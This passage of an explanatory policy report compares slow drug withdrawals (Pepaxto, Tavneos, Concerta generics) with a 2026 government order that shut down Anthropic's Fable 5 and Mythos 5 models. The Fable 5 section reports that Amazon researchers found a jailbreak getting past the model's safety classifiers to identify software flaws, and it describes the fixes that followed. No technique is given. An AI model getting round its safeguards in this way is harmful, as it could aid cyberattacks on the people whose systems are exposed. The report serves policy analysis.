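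The survival result was not statistically significant either. The hazard ratio for death was 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.44, so Pepaxto might have shortened lives considerably or lengthened them a little. The FDA acted without waiting for the 95% certainty that David Graham had accused CDER of demanding during the Vioxx dispute. It warned doctors and patients in July 2021, and its *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) cited the possible harm as one reason for finding that the drug was "not shown to be safe or effective".

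### The sponsor's change of mind

The FDA planned an advisory committee meeting on Pepaxto for 28 October 2021. Six days before the meeting, Oncopeptides stopped selling the drug in the United States, at the agency's request, and asked the FDA to withdraw the approval. The FDA cancelled the meeting. In January 2022 the company took back its request, and the agency had to start again. The committee met in September 2022 and voted 14 to 2 that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks. CDER proposed the withdrawal on 7 July 2023, more than nine months after the vote.

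The new procedure began quickly. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) reports that the notice gave Oncopeptides 15 business days to say whether it would appeal and 30 days to file. Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's biologics centre, heard the appeal. He met both sides by video on 2 October, 87 days after the proposal, for a session planned to last two hours. He issued his decision on 23 February 2024, so this last stage took longer than all the earlier steps combined.

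Oncopeptides had asked to keep Pepaxto's approval during a further study, or at least for a narrower group, such as patients who had not had a stem cell transplant. Marks refused both requests, which were much like those Covis had made for Makena. Oncopeptides had chosen the subgroup after seeing the results, and patients now had several other approved treatments. Marks cited Hamburg's Avastin decision at length, which suggests that one contested case can make later ones easier to decide.

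### How much of the delay the reform can reach

| | Avastin (breast cancer use) | Makena | Pepaxto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | 22 February 2008 | 3 February 2011 | 26 February 2021 |
| Results of failed trial submitted or announced | 16 November 2009 | 8 March 2019 | 7 May 2021 |
| Proposal to withdraw | 16 December 2010 | 5 October 2020 | 7 July 2023 |
| Final order | 18 November 2011 | 6 April 2023 | 23 February 2024 |
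| Approval to results | 21 months | 97 months | 2 months |
| Results to proposal | 13 months | 19 months | 26 months |
| Proposal to order | 11 months | 30 months | 7½ months |

Pepaxto had the shortest interval between proposal and order, and the Pink Sheet's *Oncopeptides’ Pepaxto Withdrawal Speeds Through In 7 Months Under Expedited Procedures* presented this as a sign that the reform had helped. AgencyIQ was more doubtful, pointing out that "expedited" doesn't necessarily mean fast and that the law contains little to speed up the FDA's own work.

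Pepaxto was also a much easier case than Makena. It was already off the market, only four members of the public commented, and the FDA was no longer in the middle of the Covid-19 pandemic. Avastin is probably the fairer comparison, and its withdrawal under the old procedure took only three and a half months longer than Pepaxto's, even with a full hearing. The reform did remove one source of delay, the second committee meeting, which took more than a year to arrange for Makena. A case involving a well-funded sponsor and a drug still on sale would be a better test of the new procedure, but the FDA had not used it again by December 2024.

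In each of the three cases, the time from proposal to order was only a fifth to a quarter of the time from approval to withdrawal. If the FDA had withdrawn Makena on the day CDER proposed it, the drug would still have held its approval for more than nine and a half years. The new procedure also sets no limit on the time before a proposal, which made up most of the time Pepaxto was approved.

AgencyIQ thinks the power over confirmatory trials may do more to speed up withdrawals than anything else in the reform. The table supports that view, since the wait for results varied from two months to eight years. But the time saved depends on how far along a trial is at approval. Makena's trial was already enrolling patients when the FDA approved the drug, and its American recruitment still collapsed. OCEAN produced its results so soon because little of the trial remained. AgencyIQ reports that the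 FDA has begun to ask for trials that are mostly enrolled before approval, which would deal with this problem but make some patients wait longer for drugs that work.

Most sponsors never force the FDA to use the procedure. By May 2024 the agency had withdrawn 41 of the 315 accelerated approvals it had granted since 1992, according to Troutman Pepper's *Accelerated Approval Process Is Not Without Risk* (2024), and only three of those withdrawals went to a contested order. Withdrawals had become more frequent before the reform. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites an analysis in *The Lancet Oncology* which found that 74% of all withdrawals of cancer uses up to April 2023 had come in the previous three years, almost all of which preceded the reform. IntuitionLabs also lists withdrawals in 2026, including the lymphoma uses of Xpovio in April and Tazverik in June. Sponsors of profitable drugs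 still have as much reason to refuse withdrawal as they did before the reform.

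## Tavneos and two Concerta generics: ordinary approvals under dispute in 2026

The shorter procedure that Congress wrote in 2022 covers only accelerated approvals. Withdrawing an ordinary approval still requires the older, trial-like procedure, and two disputes over such withdrawals were open in 2026. In one, CDER accuses the developer of Tavneos, a drug for a rare blood-vessel disease, of manipulating the drug's main clinical trial. The other concerns two generic versions of Concerta, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), whose approvals CDER proposed to withdraw in 2016.

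### How a failed result became a successful one

Tavneos (avacopan) treats severe ANCA-associated vasculitis, in which the immune system attacks small blood vessels and can destroy the kidneys or lungs. The usual treatment combines drugs that suppress the immune system with steroids, which have serious side effects. The FDA approved Tavneos in October 2021 as an addition to this treatment. Amgen bought the drug's developer, a small company called ChemoCentryx, a year later.

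The approval rested on one trial, ADVOCATE. The investigators randomly assigned 331 patients to Tavneos or a tapering course of the steroid prednisone, on top of other immune-suppressing drugs. An adjudication committee that did not know which treatment each patient was taking judged whether the patient was in remission at week 26 and had stayed in remission to week 52. In 2016 the FDA had told ChemoCentryx that it would consider approval only if Tavneos beat the steroid at week 52.

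CDER described what happened next in the Federal Register (2026), drawing largely on company emails and Amgen's account. The contractor that managed the data checked the database, locked it against further changes on 5 November 2019, and unblinded it, revealing which treatment each patient had received. Three days later, Pirow Bekker, the chief medical officer of ChemoCentryx, received the results. They did not show that Tavneos was superior to the steroid at week 52 (P=0.1025; the trial's plan required P<0.05). Bekker asked for an urgent check, writing, "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here." The contractor checked the committee's decisions against the paper forms and found no errors.

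Bekker and the company's head of biostatistics, Huibin Yue, then searched the unblinded data for patients whom the committee might have wrongly counted as not in remission. They picked nine, six on Tavneos and three on the steroid. Before anyone judged these patients again, Yue had a consultant calculate what the result would be if five of the Tavneos patients moved to sustained remission and none of the steroid patients did. In that calculation, the difference became statistically significant. The committee's chair reviewed the nine cases without knowing their treatments and moved five Tavneos patients to sustained remission. The contractor locked the database a second time on 20 November, and the P value was 0.0132.

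Those five patients were only about 3% of the Tavneos group. CDER's main objection is how the company chose them. The company looked only for failures that might really be successes. Its search also could not have helped the steroid group at week 52, because two of that group's three patients had left the trial early and the third had taken too much extra steroid to count. The chair did not know which treatment each patient had received, but that could not correct for a biased selection. The committee's charter also barred changes after the database was locked. Each new analysis after a disappointing one raises the chance of a false positive.

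ChemoCentryx gave the FDA only the second analysis. In December 2020 CDER asked when the company had unblinded the data, and the company gave the November 20 date but not the earlier one.

The decision to approve the drug had been close even with the better result. The 18 outside advisers were split, and the FDA's primary review team did not recommend approval. Two more senior officials decided in the drug's favour, partly because of the week-52 result and partly because patients had few other options. According to CDER, the first of these officials would not have recommended approval if he had known about the original analysis.

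### From a shareholder lawsuit to a formal proposal

The FDA learned of the first analysis because ChemoCentryx's shareholders had sued the company for securities fraud. Their expert witness, Marc Walton, described the analysis in a report filed in court in May 2025. The court dismissed the lawsuit that August without addressing his allegations, but CDER had already asked Amgen about them.

| Date | Step in the United States |
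|---|---|
| 29 May 2025 | The shareholders file Walton's report |
| 23 July 2025 | CDER asks Amgen for an explanation |
| 22 August 2025 | Amgen confirms the main facts but defends the changes |
| January 2026 | The FDA asks Amgen to withdraw Tavneos voluntarily, and Amgen refuses |
| 27 April 2026 | CDER formally proposes withdrawal |
| June 2026 | Amgen requests a hearing |
| 23 July 2026 | Amgen files its evidence |

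The January request comes from a timeline by Rheum Live (2026), and the April date from the FDA's letter to Amgen, *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026). Amgen also got an extra month to file its evidence, according to Fierce Pharma's *Europe's CHMP reverses endorsement of Tavneos as Amgen FDA hearing looms*, though it did not use all of it.

The FDA commissioner must next decide whether to hold a hearing, and the commissioner has changed twice since the proposal. Marty Makary resigned in May 2026. Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, had resigned effective 4 December and that Sara Brenner was due to take over. The FDA does not appear to have ruled on Amgen's request by that date. Tavneos stays on the market in the meantime, according to the FDA's *CDER proposes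 to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS* (2026).

### A case about evidence and honesty

CDER proposed the withdrawal on the grounds that Tavneos lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness without a reliable ADVOCATE result, and that its application contained untrue statements of material fact. Accepting the second ground would require the commissioner to withdraw the approval even if a later trial might have shown a benefit.

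CDER is taking a hard line to deter other companies. If a company could mislead the FDA, get caught after approval and keep its drug on sale while it reanalysed the data, others would have a reason to try the same.

Safety affects the balance of Tavneos's benefits and risks, although it is not a formal ground for withdrawal in this case. CDER identified 76 cases of liver injury among Tavneos users in reports up to October 2024, including 54 hospitalizations and 8 deaths. Seven patients had vanishing bile duct syndrome, a progressive destruction of the small bile ducts that the FDA had not expected when it approved the drug. CDER rated the link to Tavneos as probable in 4 of the 76 cases and possible in the other 72, so these figures do not establish that the drug caused the eight deaths. Reviewers knew about liver damage in 2021 and accepted the risk because they thought the drug worked.

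The FDA had also required a post-approval study to measure the liver risk, and ChemoCentryx had agreed to use it to test effectiveness too. As of the company's latest annual report, the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients.

### Amgen's defence

In its July filing, Amgen (2026) argued that the 2019 review corrected mistakes. The review involved nine of the 331 patients and, in Amgen's view, followed rules that the trial's protocol had set in advance. CDER accepts that one of the nine had met the criteria for remission and that the result was entered wrongly. Amgen also says that no FDA regulation forbids this kind of review and that the agency has relied on re-judged results when approving other drugs. It is reasonable to correct a known error even if it is found late, but that would justify a disclosed correction, with both analyses in the application, and the FDA saw only one.

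Amgen responded to the complaint about biased selection by having the trial's remission decisions reviewed again. The Duke Clinical Research Institute, part of Duke University's medical school, did this independently and without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Amgen counts the result as part of a body of evidence that strongly supports the drug. CDER had already rejected any such review, arguing that different reviewers can reach different answers and that repeated attempts will eventually produce a success by chance. That seems too strict for a single blinded review by outsiders, which avoids the worst fault of the 2019 search.

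The Duke review may not have helped Amgen much, though. *Tavneos* (Geddes, 2026), an update for the patient charity Vasculitis UK, summarizes the European regulator's assessment report and says that the Duke review also failed to show that Tavneos was superior to the steroid course. If so, the trial could still support a claim that Tavneos works about as well, but the FDA had ruled out approval on that basis in 2016.

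Amgen also argues that the law requires the FDA to consider all the evidence, including more than 20 studies of patients in ordinary care. Such studies include many more kinds of patients than a trial does, and for a rare disease they may be the only way to collect a lot of data quickly. But doctors choose who gets the drug, so the patients who take it may differ from those who do not. The Supreme Court's 1973 rulings also make adequate and well-controlled trials the test of effectiveness, so Amgen probably cannot win on these studies alone.

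The company's strongest argument outside the trial is that patients need the drug. More than 8,000 Americans have taken Tavneos, and treatment guidelines list it as an option. Steroids can cause diabetes, fractures, infections and depression, and the FDA acknowledged in 2021 that patients needed less toxic alternatives. Amgen warns that people whose disease is now under control could relapse if they had to switch. It also cites estimates that untreated vasculitis kills more than 80–90% of patients within a year, but those estimates don't show what losing Tavneos would do, since patients would still have the other treatments.

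Amgen says that doctors can manage the liver risk by monitoring patients and that no American patient has had vanishing bile duct syndrome. It also denies any dishonesty, arguing that CDER has identified a disagreement about methods but no untrue statement, and that the regulations did not require ChemoCentryx to report the information CDER accuses it of withholding.

In its application, ChemoCentryx referred to "the freeze of the study database" on 20 November, and a freeze did take place that day. But its trial report stated that the study team did not know patients' treatments until after the database was locked. The report mentioned only the second lock, and the statement was true only of the first. The commissioner would have to decide whether such statements are untrue or merely incomplete, and whether they affected the approval.

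Amgen asked the commissioner to rule in its favour without a hearing or, failing that, to grant one. It also petitioned for an advisory committee to hear the case instead of the usual trial-like proceeding. Amgen has confirmed the sequence of events, so the dispute is mostly about what they mean. That could make it easier for the commissioner to refuse a hearing, though Amgen has filed statements from a statistician, a rheumatologist and a liver specialist to show that factual questions remain.

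### The same drug in Europe, Britain and Canada

The European Union finished its case in just over six months. Its regulator, the European Medicines Agency, learned of the problem in January 2026, about half a year after CDER had started asking questions. The European Commission opened a review on 29 January, and the agency's scientific committee recommended ending the authorisation on 25 June. The Commission made the recommendation binding in every member state on 4 August, according to the agency's *Tavneos* (2026). The agency had hoped to move faster, and its *Timetable for the procedure* (2026) set a March target for either an opinion or a further list of questions.

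The committee's reasoning, published in Danish and other languages as the European Medicines Agency's *Videnskabelige konklusioner* (2026), was close to CDER's. It concluded that the original application data were incorrect and misleading and the whole trial unreliable. The studies in ordinary care showed little or no meaningful benefit, although some suggested that Tavneos might let patients take less steroid. The committee accepted that the disease was serious and the options limited, but it described Tavneos as an improvement to treatment rather than as indispensable. When the company offered to run a new trial, the committee replied that it had to judge the existing evidence.

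Regulators in Britain and Canada reached the same conclusion but gave current patients longer to switch. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, stopped supply to new patients on 1 September (MHRA, 2026).

| | Decision | Patients already taking Tavneos |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Authorisation ended on 4 August 2026 | Doctors should switch them to other treatments |
| Britain | Sales to new patients suspended on 1 September 2026; authorisation to end on 1 March 2027 | Supply continues for six months |
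| Canada | Drug to leave the market | Supply continues until 22 May 2027 |
| United States | Apparently none by early December 2026 | The drug remains on sale, to new patients as well |

Health Canada had first asked for more evidence, according to its notice *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* (2026). The notice also records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the ADVOCATE paper on 29 June.

Procedure probably explains much of the gap between Europe and the United States. In the EU, the company argued its case in writing and in person during the same review that produced the recommendation. In the United States, CDER first spent nine months on its own inquiry and the request for a voluntary withdrawal. Its proposal then opened a second stage, before the commissioner, which by 4 December had already lasted longer than the whole European review.

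The EU authorisation was also due to expire in January 2027. To renew it, the company would have needed to show that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, and it had no trial planned that could show this in time. The committee cited this as one reason it could not set workable conditions for keeping the drug on sale. Amgen faces no such deadline in the United States, so delay there gives it more time.

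This is a better comparison than most because the regulators were examining the same drug and the same trial, but the companies differed. Vifor held the authorisation in the EU and in Canada, and the British product carries its name. It defended the drug during the European review, but its partner CSL then promised to carry out the outcome in full, as Fierce Pharma reported. Amgen has fought at every stage, and the turnover of FDA commissioners may have slowed the American case further. The European procedure can probably settle a contested case faster, but it is much less certain how much of the gap comes from the procedure rather than from Amgen's resistance or the changes in FDA leadership.

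### Ten years over two copies of Concerta

The Concerta dispute began with a narrower question, whether two generics were bioequivalent to the brand-name drug. A generic drug's maker does not have to repeat the original trials, but it must show bioequivalence, meaning that its version delivers the same active ingredient into the body at about the same rate and in the same amount. The rate is especially important for Concerta, which releases methylphenidate slowly so that one morning tablet lasts through the day. The FDA approved a generic by Mallinckrodt in 2012 and one by Kudco in 2013.

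In November 2014 the FDA announced that it had doubts about both Concerta generics. After reviewing complaints from users, rechecking the companies' data and testing the tablets in its own laboratories, it concluded that in some people the generics might deliver the drug too slowly between 7 and 12 hours after a dose, so the effect would fade in the afternoon. The agency had found no serious safety problem. It asked the companies either to prove bioequivalence under a stricter standard within six months or to withdraw their products voluntarily.

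The FDA also changed both generics' therapeutic equivalence ratings, which it publishes in the Orange Book. They had been rated AB, which means that pharmacists can expect a generic to work like the brand. The new rating was BX, which means that the data are not sufficient to show equivalence. State substitution laws generally rely on these ratings, so pharmacists could no longer routinely fill a Concerta prescription with either generic.

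The new rating took effect without a withdrawal hearing because both approvals remained in force. Mallinckrodt sued, and a federal court in Maryland ruled for the FDA in July 2015. The change seriously hurt the companies' business, since generics get much of their sales through automatic substitution. But the companies could still sell the tablets, doctors could still prescribe them, and patients who were doing well on one of the copies could stay on it.

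Neither company gave up its approval, and CDER proposed to withdraw both approvals in October 2016. By then Lannett, another generic manufacturer, had bought the business behind the Kudco version. Mallinckrodt filed its main evidence in April 2018. In August 2026, almost ten years after the proposal, the FDA granted Lannett a hearing. For comparison, the Avastin case took 11 months from proposal to final order, including the hearing.

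The rating change may have contributed to the delay. It removed much of the risk to patients within days, so the FDA had less reason to spend staff time on a hearing about a drug with no known serious danger. The companies kept whatever sales remained while the case stayed open.

This remedy works only where a pharmacist chooses between interchangeable products. Tavneos has no interchangeable substitute, so changing a rating would not reduce its use. While the case is pending, the FDA has instead advised doctors to discuss Tavneos and the alternatives with their patients.

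## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a frontier model shut down by government order

In June 2026, less than two months after CDER proposed to withdraw Tavneos, the US Commerce Department told the San Francisco AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide that evening. The department lifted the requirement 18 days later. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the requirement as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

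### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this model can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like hacking. Both products ran on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and customers reached them over the internet.

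| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive warns officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter reaches Anthropic, which shuts both models down within hours |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet Commerce officials |
| 18 June | Four members of the House, from both parties, send the department 12 questions |
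| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter of 12 June. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Bloomberg made the letter public four days later. A US official had already confirmed to reporters that the department sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), so Anthropic's account was never the only evidence that the order existed.

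The licence requirement exempted American citizens and permanent residents but covered the company's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

The partial approval of 26 June covered only Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it. Mythos 5 came back five days before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who Mythos 5's users were.

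### The security concern, and whose word it rests on

Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about it, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

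David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the main public account from the government's side in a post on X the day after the shutdown. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, answered questions in Congress in July. Anthropic made its case in two statements, and a person familiar with the company gave Fortune more details. Each entry below relies on one side's account.

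| | Government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the jailbreak was | Sacks: it made a cyber weapon usable | It was narrow, and weaker models could do the same |
| What happened before the letter | Sacks: officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused | Person familiar with the company: it had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier word of a national security threat |
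| Use by a Chinese group | Unnamed sources: officials suspected it | Officials never raised it with the company |
| Evidence | Kessler: the government evaluated the risk itself | As of 12 June, officials had offered only verbal evidence |

Both accounts of the hours before the letter may be partly true. Politico reported that Amodei argued in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow, and that officials had asked the company to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic did not mention such a request in either of its statements. The 90 minutes could have been a final deadline after those calls had failed.

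Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was became fuller over time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described a demonstration that had found a few minor, previously known flaws. The statement of 30 June added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said it had tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, the shutdown did very little to limit what potential attackers could do. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. In late July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

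Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI. Anthropic also cites CAISI in its defence, saying that the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the changes and agree that the safeguards are extraordinarily strong. The two claims are compatible, since strong safeguards can still leave a risk that a government won't accept. Outsiders cannot tell how far CAISI's findings supported either side without seeing its evaluation.

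### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

The department usually adds a new control by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic was also an "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. One is a statutory power to set interim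 controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that applies when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The main objection is that nothing leaves the country when someone uses a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user sends a prompt and gets back an answer, but never sees the model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it also said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when the letter went out. The House had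 passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

The government could have answered that people can extract some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this to its models. Rozenshtein also suggested that a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. The Harvard essay replies that the letter imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they would help anyone build.

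Even if remote access can be an export, the letter was very broad. The military intelligence rule concerns a limited set of countries, but the order covered every foreign person, including citizens of US allies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four House members asked whether the department had followed the statute's process for identifying an emerging technology, which requires interagency review and public notice. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that a letter of this kind did not need one.

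The department's case looks strongest for foreign employees who could handle the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. It looks much weaker for people who could only type questions into Fable 5, and those people were the reason for the order. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, but he wrote before the letter's text was public. The Harvard essay, written afterwards, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

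### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order. Legion had a contract for Fable 5 and was building the model into its products, partly with developers working from Canada, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), and argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted AI model.

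The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, gives the company's view that the suit was about whether an agency can cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court decided that question in this case. The phenformin suspension lasted long enough for a judge to review it, but an order that ends within three weeks can easily escape review, and the department could use the same theory again.

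### What customers lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Few of them can have come to depend on it after three days, but Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were already using it when it was shut down. The partners who had Mythos 5 lost access for at least two weeks to a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

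Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software faced more trouble than people who used it in a chat window. Greenberg Traurig warned that some systems were set to adopt the newest model automatically, so a company might be relying on Fable 5 without having chosen it. The firm advised clients to trace every such connection and disable or reroute it.

Most customers had a close substitute available the same evening in Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous top model, which the order did not cover. Models from other companies also stayed available. Greenberg Traurig cautioned, however, that customers might need to review contracts, data-handling rules, or earlier validation work before switching.

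The political reaction abroad was strong relative to the practical losses. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Politicians in several European countries renewed their calls for AI that Washington could not switch off. In the United States, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would persuade Chinese-born researchers to leave American labs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

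### The terms of return

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Users had already complained about false alarms, because the company had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. A blocked request now goes to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

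Lutnick attached conditions. According to a letter seen by Reuters and summarized in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments.

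In its own, more detailed list, Anthropic promised government testers early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its fixes for them to test, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

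Anthropic has started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak's rating depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides had no agreed way to describe what Amazon had found. Amazon's finding, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on the draft scale.

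Anthropic's commitments covered much more than the flaw that had prompted the shutdown. President Trump's order of 2 June had kept pre-release testing voluntary, but Anthropic has now promised such testing for its most capable future models, and the government can reimpose controls. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result a licensing system in disguise.

### A quick removal under easy conditions

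The shutdown is good evidence that a government can remove a hosted model quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline within hours of one letter, while the FDA needed months for even its quickest contested withdrawals. Customers held no leftover stock, and one company could cut off every user.

The order also created the opposite incentives to those in a drug case. Anthropic had recently filed for a public share offering, and it lost its product first and had to argue afterwards, so it had good reason to settle. Both sides said from the start that they wanted a quick solution, and the government worried that a long ban would damage confidence in American AI.

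But this removal was about as easy as one could be. Fable 5 had been out for three days, whereas Vioxx had been on sale for more than five years when Merck withdrew it. Older models that could do most of the same work remained available. Fable 5's developer thought the order was wrong but obeyed it the same evening. A regulator would meet much more resistance if it tried to remove a model after two years, when hospitals and banks relied on it and its predecessor had been retired.

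In June the department imposed a licence requirement on a product that was already on sale. It did not revoke a licence, because no law had required Anthropic to have one. Congress let pre-1962 drugs stay on sale when it imposed a new requirement on them, but the department barred foreign users until it had granted a licence. That is why the removal was so fast, and why a mistake would have harmed Anthropic and its customers so much.

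### Speed without a procedure

Critics of the shutdown saw its speed as a warning. The government published no standard that Fable 5 had failed. It gave Anthropic no hearing and, by the company's account, no written evidence before the shutdown. The House members asked what criteria the department would use to lift the order and who would decide. Their deadline for answers was 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown.

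Anthropic's history with the administration made the lack of reasons more troubling. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's actions. A California judge found retaliation (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*), while an appeals court sided with the Pentagon in a separate case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). When the export order came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

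Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes, and some evidence supports him. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had matched Mythos's capability, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that same month, at the government's request. The government also lifted the controls in less than three weeks, which would be odd if the main aim had been to punish Anthropic. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought the company had brought the order on itself, because it had given the government a legal basis by advertising its models as dangerous.

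Rasser argues that the process failed whatever the motive. Even if Amazon's finding was as serious as Sacks said, the government had no trusted way to check one technology company's claim about another, and no established remedy milder than a shutdown. Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with a new classifier, which it built in about two weeks. If officials had had a clear power to order such a fix, they might have been able to leave Fable 5 running in the meantime, or to restrict only its security functions. Sacks says they asked for a fix first, but a request made in private phone calls leaves no record that outsiders can examine.

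The Cato Institute opposes an FDA for AI but considers the June process worse in some respects than formal licensing, which would at least provide public reasons and a chance to appeal. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a clear statutory process. This position is partly self-interested, but Anthropic held it before the order arrived. Earlier that month, Amodei had published an essay calling for such a power, with protection against political favouritism.

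An opaque process may also make dangerous flaws harder to find. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies could tell the government less if disclosures might lead to a sudden shutdown. Kessler, by contrast, told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary programme. A week after Kessler's testimony, Ted Lieu, one of the four House members who had questioned the June order, was co-sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

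## Why withdrawal is slow: the causes the cases share

One letter took Fable 5 offline in an evening, but the contested drug cases lasted from three months (phenformin) to about 50 years (the last of the pre-1962 drugs). These cases share several causes of delay. Evidence arrives slowly, and the sponsor controls much of it. Once a drug is on sale, the regulator has to build a case against it, while the sponsor keeps earning money and can demand a hearing. Patients and doctors defend the drug, and withdrawing it means admitting that the approval turned out badly.

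Disputes become well known partly because they drag on, so these cases may make withdrawal look slower than it usually is. Studies of many withdrawals can help check for this bias.

### How long withdrawals usually take

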